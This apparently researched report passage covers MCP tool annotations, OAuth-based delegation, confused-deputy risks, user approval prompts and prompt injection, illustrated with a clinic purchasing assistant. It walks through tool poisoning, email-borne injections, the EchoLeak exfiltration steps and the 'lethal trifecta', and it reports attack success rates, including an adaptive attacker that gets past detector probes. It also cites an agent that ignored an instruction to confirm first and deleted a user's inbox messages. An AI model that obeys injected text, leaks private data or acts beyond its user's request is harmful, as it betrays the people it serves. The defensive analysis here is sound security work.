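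#### How many tools have them

The estimated share of tools without annotations varies with the sample. Trofimov and Novikov queried the remote servers in MCP's official registry in July 2026 and collected 98,291 tools, of which 26.0% had no annotations. However, one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four annotations on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share was 47.2%. In Afsar's random sample of servers that run locally, it was 58.8%. Each server in that sample annotated either all its tools or none, which suggests that annotation depends more on the developer's habits than on the individual tool.

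Only 3.1% of the tools in the census had a label declaring a destructive operation, and the dominant publisher hardly affected this number. The low share does not prove that authors hide risks, since many tools are harmless, but it does mean that a host that prompts only for declared dangers will rarely do so.

#### What hosts do with them

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents handle a tool call under default settings. In 39 of them, labeling a tool as destructive changed nothing. The hosts that prompt for approval do so with or without the label, and the rest ignore it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, does use such labels to decide how to handle a call. Microsoft's editor VS Code skips its approval prompt for tools labeled read-only.

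Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 host applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs the tool could run without anyone's approval. If every host followed the cautious defaults and asked for approval unless a tool's label marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the share would drop to 5.4%. Part of the drop would come from heeding the destructive labels that most hosts now ignore, and part from asking for approval when a label is missing.

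This would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share that prompts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who face that many prompts may start approving them unread, but the study counted only whether a prompt appears, not whether users read it.

The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools labeled as safe. Some of those labels may be defensible, because the language models that classified the tools sometimes counted a reversible action as destructive. But the researchers' software had missed most destructive tools, and including those raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. So even published tools whose authors probably meant no harm carry false safety labels at a measurable rate.

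### Whether an untrusted label has any use

The developers of MCP argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the tool's title. As a compromise, the specification calls annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

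Hosmer's position is strong for any host that follows the cautious defaults, because such a host already treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. A "destructive" label from an unknown author therefore adds no information, and a "read-only" label can only make the host less careful, which is what a dishonest author would want. The Model Context Protocol post concedes the point for `readOnlyHint`, since skipping a confirmation makes sense only if one believes the label.

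But most hosts do not follow the defaults. If a host would otherwise run everything without asking, a warning from an unknown author is useful. The author has little reason to make a harmless tool look dangerous, and heeding the warning adds at most one unnecessary prompt. Hosts should therefore let untrusted labels add precautions but not remove them.

Defenders of annotations reply that a label can be one input to a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules to each call. One rule might require approval for every destructive tool, and another might block tools with outside contact once a session has read private data. The second rule takes account of earlier activity because a tool's label cannot show the risk of combining it with other tools. According to the post, the labels can be imperfect as long as the engine compares them with other signals.

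The reply works best when the other signals include who wrote the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can correct a wrong label and hold someone accountable for it. With a stranger's server, the engine needs an independent way to detect a lie, such as a code review or a record of the tool's network traffic. The label then adds little for tools already examined, though it can still help decide which ones to examine first. According to the post, most clients don't make this distinction yet and treat any installed server as trusted.

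### Hints and contracts

The post separates hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some authors get it wrong, while a contract is something the system enforces. If a proposed label is valuable only when it is true, its supporters want a contract, which the post argues belongs in the permission system, the connection or the environment where the tool runs.

For the file search, `readOnlyHint` indicates that the search changes nothing but does not guarantee it. The person running the tool can guarantee it by giving the tool a read-only account, and can also block its network access. The tool then cannot delete a file, change a folder's permissions or upload the search term, whatever its author wrote. A cap on processor time and disk space would prevent the oversized index.

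Enforcement of this kind can stop a tool from doing too much, but it can't make a tool search the cloud storage that its description mentions. It therefore has no effect on most cases of overclaiming, the most common fault that Shi and colleagues found. To find these cases, someone has to test the tool or compare its description with its code. If the missing function is a safeguard, such as the approval step for trading orders, the host can supply its own.

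Trofimov and Novikov use "contract" somewhat differently. They want tools to declare the properties a program needs to recover from failures, such as a key for repeated requests, a way to look up an outcome and a way to reverse an action. They identify eight kinds of failure that such declarations would help prevent, and find that current annotations fully cover none of them. These declarations would be far more precise than yes-or-no hints, but they would be only the tool author's claims until someone tested them or the server's behaviour confirmed them.

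### Proposed annotations since March 2026

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would label how sensitive data is and how far to trust it. Another would add a broad set of labels for corporate governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add one hint, called `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

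None of the five original proposals has become part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. MCP's contributors set up an interest group to consider the proposals together. Its charter of 20 April 2026 lists four drafts under discussion, including two of the original five. The other two concern checks before a tool call and the choice of model for a tool. The group can only make recommendations, and the core maintainers decide.

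The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list of revisions in the July specification, contains no new annotation for tool behaviour. The specification does use the word "annotation" for a new marker that copies an argument into the headers of a web request, but this marker describes only where a value is sent. The protocol's list of changes since July contains only an updated reference for client registration and a fix to some message formats.

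The interest group has also considered two larger changes: letting labels change from one call to the next, and giving results their own labels. Labels on results could be more informative than the current ones, because a fixed label on a tool has to cover everything the tool may return. A file search, for example, may return a public leaflet on one call and a confidential contract on the next.

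## Permission to act on someone's behalf

Even with an accurate description of place_order, a host still has to determine whether the assistant may use the tool, and for whom. Both depend on authority, which means the actions that someone has permitted a system to carry out and the person or organisation it acts for.

Authority differs from ability, which is everything the system could do, and from intention, which is what the user wanted. Suppose the supplier's program accepts orders of any size, the clinic lets the assistant spend up to €500 per order, and the user wants a box of gloves that costs €6.

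| Order | Can the system place it? | Has the clinic permitted it? | Did the nurse want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boxes of medium gloves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 boxes of large gloves | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 boxes of medium gloves, after a slip with a zero | Yes | No | No |
| A €3,000 centrifuge that the nurse asked for | Yes | No | Yes |

The order for large gloves is the hardest to catch, because it is under the spending limit and the supplier has no reason to reject it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what its user intended.

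In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of a permission a principal, the "unit of accountability". They call a principal shared by several people a protection group. If all the clinic's nurses order through one purchasing account, the supplier's records show only that the clinic ordered, so the clinic needs its own log to find out which nurse made each request.

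### Least privilege

Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information. Under this principle, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can affect one another and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

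Under least privilege, the credential for place_order would only allow the assistant to create orders with one supplier, for delivery to the clinic's own address. It should not allow the assistant to add a new address. The clinic also needs a monthly spending limit, because a €500 limit per order does not cap the total across many orders.

Two of the other principles apply to how the clinic writes its rules. One is to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. People quickly notice a mistake in a list of permissions because it usually blocks something legitimate, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The other principle, complete mediation, requires checking every access and being wary of any shortcut that relies on an earlier check, such as an "always allow" button.

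Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a conventional program. A payroll program does the same job every month, so its developer can list the privileges it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so its developer cannot know in advance which privileges a request will require and has a reason to grant more than most tasks use. Some risk remains even when an agent has only the privileges it needs. To buy gloves, the assistant needs the right to spend the clinic's money, and text it reads from other people could lead it to misuse that right.

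### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler could write debugging output to any file its user named. The operating system also let it write to files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

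The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the user did not. According to Hardy, the obvious fixes fail. Barring the compiler from writing in other directories would have blocked legitimate requests from users. Protecting only the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file.

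Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and give the holder access to it. Under this design, the user hands the compiler a ticket for an output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to that file.

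The purchasing assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It works for the nurse and holds the clinic's payment rights, but it also reads the supplier's emails. The supplier can legitimately provide facts, such as a price or a new product code, but it has no right to decide what the clinic buys. Suppose the supplier writes in an email that most clinics now order 60 boxes at a time, and the assistant orders 60. The order costs €360, which is under the limit, and the request carries the clinic's valid credentials whether the nurse or the email prompted it.

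It is harder to assign the right authority to the assistant's actions than to the compiler's. The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could set the authority for each. A model has no such separation, and its output doesn't reliably show whose words led to the call.

A host can still adapt Hardy's solution by turning the nurse's request into a single-use permit for one order of medium gloves, at most 20 boxes, from this supplier. The assistant could not use that permit to buy 60. However, something other than the model that reads the emails has to create the permit, and a strict permit would also block a sensible substitute when the usual gloves are out of stock. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow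 integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input does not influence trusted results. A purchasing assistant cannot fully meet that standard, because the price has to come from the supplier.

### How a person delegates access

If a clinic gave the assistant its password for the supplier's shop, the assistant could do everything the clinic can do there until someone changed the password. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, replaces the password with a limited token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to servers that hosts reach over the web. For place_order, the steps would be as follows.

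1. The client inside the clinic's host calls the supplier's server without a token. The server refuses. Its reply should state the scope that the call requires, and it leads the client to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. A scope is a named permission, such as `orders:create`.
2. The client opens a page of the authorization server in the office manager's browser. Its request specifies the scope and the intended recipient, which is the server where the client will use the token.
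3. The manager logs in and sees a consent screen with the client's name. The password goes to the authorization server and never to the assistant.
4. If the manager agrees, the browser returns a code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. The client also has to present a secret that it created earlier, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The supplier's server must reject a token that has expired or that the authorization server issued for a different recipient.
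6. When the token expires, the client needs a new one. It may hold a refresh token, with which it can get a new access token without the manager.

The scope restricts what a token permits, and a short lifetime reduces the harm if the token leaks. Naming the intended recipient prevents a dishonest supplier from using the clinic's token at the clinic's email provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service, so the supplier's server needs a separate token to call a delivery company's system.

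A token's scope can grow over time. If a call needs more than the token covers, the server returns the name of the missing scope, and the client should request a new token that combines the old and new scopes. This keeps the client from losing permissions it still needs, but it works against least privilege because the protocol has no step for dropping a scope after the task that needed it.

Servers also have to treat the name of something as separate from permission to use it. For example, a server may issue a number for a shopping basket so that later calls can refer to it. Model Context Protocol describes such a number as "a name, not a capability", so a server with a login should check on every call that the caller has permission to use the basket. Without a login, anyone who has the number can use the basket, so the number should be hard to guess and expire after a while.

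### What the July 2026 rules add and leave out

An assistant with many connections deals with many authorization servers, one of which may be malicious. In a mix-up attack, the malicious server tricks the client into sending it a code or token that a legitimate server issued. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required the client to record which issuer it expects before opening the browser, and to stop if the response names a different one. However, authorization servers do not yet have to include their name in the response. If a server omits it and has never announced that it would include it, the client continues without this protection. According to the specification, a later version is expected to make the name compulsory.

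The July rules also bind a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them. If the supplier moves to a new authorization server, the clinic's client must not use its old credentials there and has to register again.

In the recommended form of registration, the client's developer publishes a short file at a web address, which serves as the client's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) specifies that the authorization server fetches this file, compares it with the request and shows the client's name on the consent screen. The protocol added this method in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in July 2026 deprecated the older one, in which clients registered themselves automatically. The file still cannot prove which program on a user's computer sent the request, so a malicious program there could pose as a familiar one.

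*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice with no fundamentally new concepts. That seems right, and it means the changes share a limit of OAuth, which can establish that the clinic let this client place orders but not that the nurse wanted this order. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a commentary from the security vendor Tigera, lists agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit as outside the specification. This is a little too strong, since MCP requires servers to control access and recommends that clients log tool use and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, though it leaves the method to each developer.

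### Open servers on the internet

Authorization is optional in MCP. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the public internet four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers and audited 414 by sending them test requests. Of the audited servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

Some of the servers without OAuth controlled access with fixed tokens or keys instead. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. That may be fine for some of them, since a server that only returns public documentation has little to protect besides its running costs.

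The 91.8% figure is also probably too high for MCP servers in general. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed an opening exchange without authentication, and excluded those that returned an authentication error. Servers that follow MCP's authorization rules would normally return that error, so the audit mostly missed them.

More worryingly, Padilla found that 687 tools across the 640 servers appeared to run shell commands on the server's machine without requiring credentials. This count is based largely on the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, so some may do less than they appear to. Where a tool does run commands this way, anyone who finds the server can run programs on it.

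The audit also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, 19 of which were public when Padilla wrote. One was a confused deputy. A document-processing server had a tool that fetched any web address, including an internal address that outsiders could not reach. Response times indicated that the server made the request with its own network access, for whoever asked. The server's developer then restricted the tool to approved sites.

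Padilla worked alone, so independent replication would be useful. Of the servers found in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Many were probably experiments. Padilla attributes the lack of login requirements to MCP's initial focus on local servers, where the operating system controls access, and to server-building kits that leave authentication off by default when a server goes online.

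### The dispute over local servers

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command on its own machine. The server runs with the rights of whoever started it, and MCP's OAuth rules do not apply. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* describes a dispute over these start commands that became public in April 2026.

Researchers at OX Security found that MCP's official code would run any command it was given to start a server, even if no server started. In GPT Researcher, a research tool, the command came from the user. The researchers report that they ran commands on six companies' live services and that their work led to ten vulnerability listings rated high or critical. They want a fix in MCP's own code because they do not believe tens of thousands of developers will each discover the danger and guard against it.

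Anthropic replied that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose adapter connects applications to MCP servers, also said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers, and it holds developers responsible for securing their code.

Anthropic's reply is persuasive for someone at their own computer, because starting a program means running a command that they could have typed themselves. They need to see that command clearly, and a Model Context Protocol enhancement proposal requires clients with one-click installation to display the exact command in full, with a warning, before running it.

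The reply is much weaker for a web service that accepts start commands from its visitors. A visitor cannot give permission on behalf of the company that owns the machine, so the service becomes a confused deputy, using the company's rights to carry out a stranger's command. The service's developer made the mistake, but MCP's maintainers could make such mistakes less likely, for example by having the official code accept only approved commands unless a developer changes the setting. Although this would break some legitimate set-ups, OX has the better case on the default. Its estimate of 200,000 servers at risk, however, measures potential exposure, not actual break-ins.

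### "The user approved the connection"

When an agent does something unwelcome, its developer might argue that the user approved the connection, so the action was authorized. The argument needs three premises:

1. Someone with the right to approve the connection did so, and knew what they were connecting.
2. The approval covered this kind of action.
3. An action of an approved kind is authorized, whatever led to it.

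The person who approves a connection often has the right to make it and a fair idea of what is being connected, as when an office manager logs in at the clinic's regular supplier. This doesn't hold if a malicious program poses as the clinic's assistant on the consent screen, or if the "user" is a visitor to someone else's server. If a server has no login, there may have been no approval.

Software can check part of the premise about the kind of action, since the token lists its scopes. But a scope can be too broad to settle the question. `orders:create` covers both gloves and centrifuges, and distinguishing them would require a separate rule. People also consent to what they expect a tool to do from its description, and Shi and colleagues found that about one MCP tool in ten does not match its description. If `place_order` also added the clinic to a marketing list and its description didn't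 mention this, the manager's approval would not cover it.

The weakest premise is that the cause of an action doesn't matter. Companies do rely on standing permissions. An employee with a company card does not need approval for each purchase, and a shop that accepts the card has done nothing wrong. But the employee holds the card for the company's purposes. If a salesman talks the employee into buying something the company has no use for, the purchase is a misuse of the card even if it is within the limit. The 60 boxes that the supplier's email suggested are a similar case. The manager's approval entitles the supplier to accept the order, but it does not show that the assistant was acting for the clinic when it placed the order. The approval could also outlast the purpose it was given for.

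### Approving each action

A host could ask the nurse to confirm every order instead of relying on the original approval. She knows what she wanted, so she can catch the large gloves that a spending limit would miss. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a rule a prescript, which must be followed before access and creates "an opportunity for human judgment". How well it works depends on how often people use that opportunity.

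Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

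The group that set its own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that reviewed everything and 14.5 points less than the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions reached them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

People who approved every action let through fewer unrequested actions than people who set rules, but they still let through about 40%. The group that set rules wrote 140 of them, four each, which implies 35 people. Together they faced 245 unrequested actions and let through 148, or 60%. The rate for people who reviewed every action was 20.1 points lower. The money and messages were not real, so participants may have been less careful than at work. They may also have found some of the extra actions helpful.

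Salerno and colleagues found that people who work in software check requests more or less carefully depending on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired of prompts. A host that offered the nurse "always allow" after her tenth approval in a row could be making that mistake.

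*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Even a short command can be hard to judge if it runs a script whose contents the prompt does not show. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented it.

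People who turn off permission prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work instead of approving each action in advance. This suits programming, where people can often undo a change, better than payments, where the supplier may have shipped the order by the time the nurse interrupts.

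Per-action approval therefore answers the objection only when the person can understand the prompt and is paying enough attention to read it. For place_order, the host should show the product, quantity, total price and delivery address, taken from the request and not from the model's summary. Orders that match a single-use permit could go through without a prompt, which would keep prompts rare. Software has to enforce the limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

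For expensive orders, the clinic could require approval from two people. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys to open. The second approval protects against one careless click, as long as the second person does not approve just because the first did.

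## Untrusted content and dangerous combinations of tools

Tokens, spending limits and approvals control what an assistant may do, but not whose words it acts on, so they don't rule out prompt injection.

The problem arises because the host joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result into one long sequence. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also part of the input, and training makes models tend to respect them without guaranteeing that they will.

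Databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type part of a database command into a web form, and a careless program would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they use the same ability to understand an email as to understand a request. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a message, because sometimes the user wants it to follow one. For example, a nurse might ask the assistant to do what the head doctor's email asks.

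### Injected instructions and wrong data

A tool can work exactly as described and still deliver a prompt injection. For example, read_inbox can return an email in which a stranger has written a request to the assistant. Anthropic gives the example of a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without picking a victim, and it may work on any agent that summarises one of them.

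In tool poisoning, the attacker's instruction is in the tool's description or in the explanation of its arguments. The host usually gives the model all the descriptions at the start, so a poisoned one can affect a session even if the model never calls that tool. The attacker has to control a server, which is harder than sending an email, but the text then reaches every session that uses the server. The server's owner can also add the instruction after users have approved the connection.

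Unlike an injection, wrong data contains no instruction. If a supplier's email gives Monday as the delivery date and the goods arrive on Thursday, the assistant may correctly treat the date as information and still plan badly. A model immune to injection would make the same mistake, and the remedy is to check the date against another source. Some messages are hard to classify as one or the other. An email warning that an account will close unless the clinic confirms its details today may contain no instruction to an AI system, but it could mislead the assistant just as it could a person.

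Hosts often do little to catch poisoned tool descriptions. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of tool poisoning on seven hosts. Five of the hosts did not check descriptions before passing them to the model, and MCP does not require them to. Some approval windows showed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long one, so they could approve a call without seeing a stolen password at the end.

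Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. However, six of their seven hosts ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their experiment provides little evidence about models. For that, they cite MCPTox, an earlier benchmark built on 45 live servers. Its poisoned tool descriptions worked most often against the now outdated o1-mini, at 72.8% of the time, and all 20 agents tested refused in fewer than 3% of cases. They also cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them.

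### EchoLeak

One of the best documented cases of injection through a tool result is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft and published an account in June 2025. The data could leave a company in four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. The employee did not have to open it.
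2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents.
3. Text in the email led Copilot to put confidential information into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but it missed this text, which was worded as if for a human reader.
4. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, as browsers do with images, and this delivered the information to the outsider. Copilot accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside address.

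Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes this as data theft with zero user interaction. The employee didn't click on anything, but they did have to ask a question that brought up the email.

Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected none of them. The known harm is therefore limited to Aim's demonstration that an outsider could extract material Copilot had retrieved for an employee. The attack got past both of Microsoft's safeguards, a filter and a list of approved sites.

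### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to access private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in a June 2025 blog post. If an agent has all three, an attacker may be able to make it send out its user's data, even if every tool works as intended.

Three of the clinic's connections supply the ingredients:

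| Connection | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_patient_calendar | Yes | Only if patients can add comments | No |
| read_inbox | Some | Yes | No |
| send_email | No | No | Yes |

None of these tools alone can leak the calendar to an outsider. But if the assistant has all three, a stranger could email a request for next week's appointments, and the assistant could read them and send them out. The clinic has permitted each action, and each tool's description is accurate, so a check on any single call might find nothing wrong.

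Two tools can be enough to complete the trifecta. The mailbox also holds private material, such as contracts, so read_inbox and send_email complete it without the calendar. If patients can leave a comment when they book online, read_patient_calendar and send_email complete it without the inbox.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but prompt injection can do other damage. If the assistant has read_inbox and send_email, a stranger might get it to send a false notice in the clinic's name, which requires no private data. A checklist based on the trifecta should therefore also include actions that would be harmful if an outsider chose them.

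#### Recording risks for sets of tools

The clinic's six connections form 15 pairs and 20 triples:

C(6, 2) = (6 × 5) / 2 = 15

C(6, 3) = (6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2) = 20

Six risk notes, one per connection, would miss the calendar leak, because it arises from a combination of connections. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools, so nobody will write a note on each. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

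The clinic only needs to record the smallest dangerous sets of tools, because adding a tool doesn't close a path that the existing tools have already opened. For example, recording the pair of read_inbox and send_email covers the four sets of three tools that contain both. If the clinic also notes which ingredients of the trifecta each connection supplies, a short program can find every set that has all three ingredients.

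The notes have to describe where data can go, which a tool's name may not make clear. A search tool sends the search term to whoever runs the search engine, even though its name suggests that it only reads. In EchoLeak, data could leave through the display of an answer rather than through a tool. MCP's `openWorldHint` label is too coarse for this purpose because it does not show whether a tool receives text from outsiders, sends data to them, or both.

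### How often attacks succeed

A success rate for prompt injection means little unless the reader also knows the number of attempts, which safeguards were switched on, and who wrote the attacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for new models. The company collects attacks through public competitions with prizes and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives the tracker's figures for how often injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

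Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, also includes an edition of Gray Swan's benchmark from the first half of 2026. This edition has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
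| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In that comparison, the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These numbers are not directly comparable with the tracker's because the benchmark has changed since then.

The newest models do somewhat worse on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* adds attacks to tasks of this kind and reports the following success rates at k = 5, where k is the number of tries per test:

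| Model | Attack success | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |

The margins overlap, so the order of neighbouring models could be due to chance. Across the 21 models in the original comparison, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. PromptArmor is a security vendor and advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates on frontier models, so it has a commercial reason to look for strong attacks. Real attackers also have a reason to look for strong attacks, so the results may be more realistic.

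OpenAI's tests separate direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the same model, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the related models Terra and Luna. In October, Cross reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which means 2.87% succeeded. OpenAI's models are therefore much weaker against attacks that arrive through tools than against direct attacks by users. These rates are shares of test attempts and do not predict how often a company will suffer a breach.

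#### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails can try something else. Anthropic therefore also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test's 40 programming scenarios. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The card covers two versions of Shade, an earlier one and a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks.

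| Model, with thinking on | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The percentages are shares of all attempts. A probe is a detector that inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. For Opus 5, a stronger attacker raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90%. Any published rate therefore applies only to the model and attacker tested, and it can go out of date when either improves.

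Shade has advantages most attackers lack. It practises on the exact scenarios in the test, while an outsider usually does not know how a company has set up its agent. An outsider's hundreds of failed attempts could also reveal the attack.

When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The stronger Shade's attacks succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 the easier ones. The combined success rate matters most to users, and by that measure a filter meant to prevent hacking has made the product more vulnerable to attacks like Shade's.

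### What repetition does to a low rate

If each hostile message succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is P = 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. At 0.1% per message it is about 18%, and at 0.01% about 2%. To keep it below 1%, the rate per message would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

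The formula tends to overstate the danger to a single target because real attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat describes tests from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would then predict a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and nearly 100% long before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Evidently, attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others. The formula comes closer in Gray Swan's benchmark. For Fable 5, the success rate was 0.6% at one attempt, from which the formula predicts 8.6% at 15 attempts. The measured rate was 6.5%.

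The same dependence helps an attacker who has many targets. If a thousand clinics use the same assistant, one email sent to all of them may fail everywhere or succeed in most clinics. The average number of successes could be the same as if the attempts were independent, but the losses would happen at the same time.

For the clinic, the number of attempts depends mostly on how easily strangers can reach the model. A public address lets an outsider try as often as they like, with almost no effort or expense. An assistant that reads messages only from known suppliers gives outsiders fewer chances, although an attacker can take over a supplier's account.

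### Defences outside the model

Detectors are the easiest defence to add because they don't require changes to the agent's tools or tasks. Anthropic's products combine the probes, which examine incoming content, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic tested both layers on 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without the safeguards and never with them. However, the attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the new defences.

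The probes were much less effective at stopping an attacker that did adapt. They cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36, so the probes would slow down an attacker with 200 tries but rarely stop it.

Other defences rely on fixed rules that ordinary software enforces. They work whether or not the model has believed the attacker.

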